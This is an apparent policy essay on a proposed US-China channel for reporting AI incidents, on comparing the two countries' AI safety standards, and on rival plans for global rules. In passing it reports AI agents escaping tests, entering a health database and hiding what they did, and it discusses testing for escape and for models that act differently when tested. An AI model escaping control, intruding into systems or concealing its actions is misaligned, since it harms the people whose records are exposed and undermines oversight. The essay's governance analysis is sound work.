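Bessent's description depends on a government learning when one of its country's models causes trouble. That is a reasonable expectation for a closed American model, which runs on computers its developer controls, but less so for Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Moonshot may not know what someone in another country is doing with it, and Beijing would know even less. For open models, the government of the country where the system is running may have to send the warning, and a line between Washington and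 Beijing would not help if that country is Britain or Brazil.

### Who would answer

China and the United States have had direct lines before, but Chinese officials have often not answered them. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary.

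The telephones worked in all these cases. Chinese officials have been reluctant to speak before the leadership decides on a position, which can take hours or days. Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure. In 2023 its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Some Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, because they would expect to be able to defuse a crisis by phone.

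The first of these problems could be serious in an AI incident, since an agent can spread through a network while officials wait for instructions. The last is less of a problem, because a warning about an escaped agent does not make it safer for American ships to approach China. Beijing therefore has less reason to fear the line.

A useful remedy is to send notices that need no political reply. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran permanently staffed centres that sent each other notices of missile launches in an agreed format. The duty officer at the other end only had to receive the message and pass it on. The centres handled routine messages, so their staff knew what to do when an unusual one arrived. American and Chinese officials could exchange a weekly test message and occasional notices about incidents that are already public. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical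 ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested beginning with limited "selective sharing", including discussion of public information.

Neither government has said who would staff the AI channel. Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to handling an overnight attack on a power station. The officials on duty would need to understand the technical evidence and be able to reach the people who can act on it. The planned military memorandum also raises the question of which line to use, because nobody may know at first whether an intrusion came from a company or an army. A sender who is unsure should probably use both.

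Governments will also depend on companies for nearly all the information they report. OpenAI's engineers would know about an escape before anyone in Washington did, and they might investigate for a day before telling their own managers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, pointed out that the proposed system leaves out the private sector. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told the UN Security Council that he favours fast, shared incident reporting.

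### What a notice could contain

Suppose that in June OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese health database instead of an Australian one. The Americans would most need to tell Beijing that a company's test had gone wrong and nobody had ordered an attack. They could also give the time the intrusion began, the internet addresses the model used, the time the company shut it down and the name of an engineer to call. Qi Haotian's proposed report form covers much of this.

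Chinese engineers could use these details to find the model's activity in their own records and block anything still running. The notice would not have to describe how the model worked or how capable it was.

The hardest detail to share would be how the model got in. The Chinese would want to know which flaw it had used so they could fix it. But if the model had found a previously unknown flaw, American intelligence agencies might want to keep it secret for their own use. The same software may also run in American hospitals, where leaving the flaw unfixed would put patients' records at risk. The two governments could agree in advance that every notice will name the affected software, even if it does not fully explain the attack.

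A notice might also be false. A government whose hackers had been caught could claim that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory, and the channel would make that claim more convincing by giving it an official form. The recipient should therefore check whether the intrusions stop after the promised shutdown. If they stop within minutes, the story becomes more believable, though a hacker could stop at that moment too. If they continue for a week, the story is probably untrue.

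Even an honest sender cannot always give a complete account. Investigations of the Hugging Face attack reportedly found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, so the company's own records may be misleading. The sender should state its level of confidence in the first notice and send a second when investigators know more.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's defenders' requests for help. The defenders therefore turned to a Chinese open model. Governments could use the dialogue to compare ways of giving trusted defenders access to capable models in an emergency, which would be useful even if no notice is ever sent to Beijing.

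The two countries do not yet agree on what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more optimistic. He told Lim and Kok that the system requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. This seems right for receiving a warning, though sending one requires somewhat more trust.

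### Similar rules with different tests

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, does not think arms control is a suitable model for AI at this stage. According to China Daily, he thinks that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and that standards, principles and guidelines would be more realistic to negotiate. The two countries already share some of these without having negotiated them.

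Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards and company papers. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, then judged how much the two countries' positions overlapped.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
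| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and outside experts |
| Moderate | Poor explainability, bias, fragile performance, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, legal liability |

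This is good evidence that officials in both countries worry about many of the same things, but weaker evidence that they would accept the same rules. The ratings are judgements that two of the researchers made separately and then reconciled by discussion. The evidence also includes 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones.

More importantly, 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The comparison therefore describes what the two governments had in common in 2024, and the overlap may have shrunk since.

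American and Chinese documents both treat opaque AI as a problem, but they don't share a standard for explainability. American authors are more hopeful about governing AI through better explanations, while Chinese authors tend to stress how hard the problem is. The Chinese company SenseTime lists "interpretability risk" as a separate danger. None of this gives an engineer a way to decide whether a particular system is explainable enough to use.

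The difference is clearer for chemical weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests. It first put them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, but later renamed the category. Biden's order focused instead on how much an AI system would help someone make a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet.

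Two governments could both announce that they test models for chemical risks and reach opposite conclusions about the same two models, if one tests for dangerous content and the other tests how much a model helps. A model that copies out an encyclopedia article on a poison gas might fail a content test, even though it has given no real help. Another model passes that test because it refuses every question that mentions weapons, but it is much more dangerous because it helps a user fix a failed chemical reaction without asking what the product is for.

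Chinese practice was already changing in 2024. A Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one draft of its safety requirements for generative AI, then removed the reference from a later draft. The two countries also differed over which systems developers should attack to find weaknesses. American guidance concentrated on the most capable general models, while a Chinese standard covered all kinds of machine learning. The Chinese standard included attacks by testers who can see only a model's answers and by testers with full access to its inner workings.

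### Company frameworks and international standards

Companies can adopt a common standard without waiting for their governments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024, although China's government did not join the official statement. The companies promised to set thresholds at which the most serious risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them.

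But each company chooses its own thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In China, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The two frameworks have a similar structure, but they would amount to a shared safety standard only if developers in both countries ran comparable tests and stopped at comparable results.

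The United States and China come closest to a common rulebook in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. The two bodies' joint committee on AI has American and Chinese members and held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. Under its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that manages AI must assess risks, make someone responsible for them, keep records and correct problems. China published a national version in 2024, and companies in both countries can ask auditors to certify that they follow the standard.

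ISO/IEC 42001 is a useful shared safety standard, but it covers procedure and doesn't set how safe a model must be. It contains no maximum error rate and no list of things a model must refuse to do. Two companies could both earn a certificate even if one released models that the other considered far too dangerous.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could develop standards alongside restricted Chinese organisations. An American engineer may therefore be able to discuss a testing standard with a Huawei engineer even though their companies could not work together on a product. Both Trump and Biden wanted American engineers in standards committees, partly to stop China from dominating them. Hawley's bill, which would ban exchanging information about AI research, could put this standards work at risk.

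The most valuable next step would be a common method for a test that both countries find difficult. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two candidates, measuring the risk that a model will escape control and testing a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. American and Chinese developers both need to solve these problems, and they could agree on how to run the tests while keeping their results secret. It would be much harder to agree on which result should require a developer to stop, because stopping could delay a product.

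### China's planned law

A binding Chinese law could bring the two countries' practices closer together or push them further apart. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng. That life cycle normally runs from collecting the training data to switching the system off. Such standards could require developers to retest a model after each update.

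Chinese legal scholars have published two complete, unofficial drafts of an AI law. The one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a national administration for AI. The other would rely on existing government bodies, advised by a committee of experts. A single regulator would give American officials a counterpart in Beijing with clear authority over frontier models, which they now lack.

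If the law requires tests for dangerous abilities before release, China will have made compulsory what Bessent wants to discuss as a "best practice". The American process for evaluating models' cyber abilities is voluntary. Developers in both countries might then run similar tests, but only the Chinese developers would be legally required to. The law could instead focus on political content, as earlier Chinese rules on AI services did, and would then do little to create a standard that Americans could share.

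### Competing plans for global rules

The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. Two days later, before his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

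Chinese officials want much broader rules. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In September a foreign reporter had asked whether China was changing its approach, since the new incident channel looked more like the narrow, safety-only arrangement Washington preferred. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) records the foreign ministry spokesperson's answer that the UN should remain the main forum and that China would also keep talking to the United States. The answer left open whether Beijing regards the channel as a first step or a concession.

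In July 2026 China also launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to the developing world by promising to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", a clear reference to American chip controls.

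Beijing can use the organisation to present export controls as a threat to poorer countries, while Washington can point to the organisation's membership list to dismiss Chinese safety proposals as a bid for influence. Both claims are partly right, which makes it harder for either government to adopt a technical standard the other has proposed. A standard from the ISO and IEC has a better chance because neither government owns it.

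The incident channel avoids the dispute because it requires neither a global regulator nor American approval of China's new organisation. But it leaves out every other country. When an OpenAI model entered the Australian Medicare service in June, the Australian government was the one that most needed a warning.
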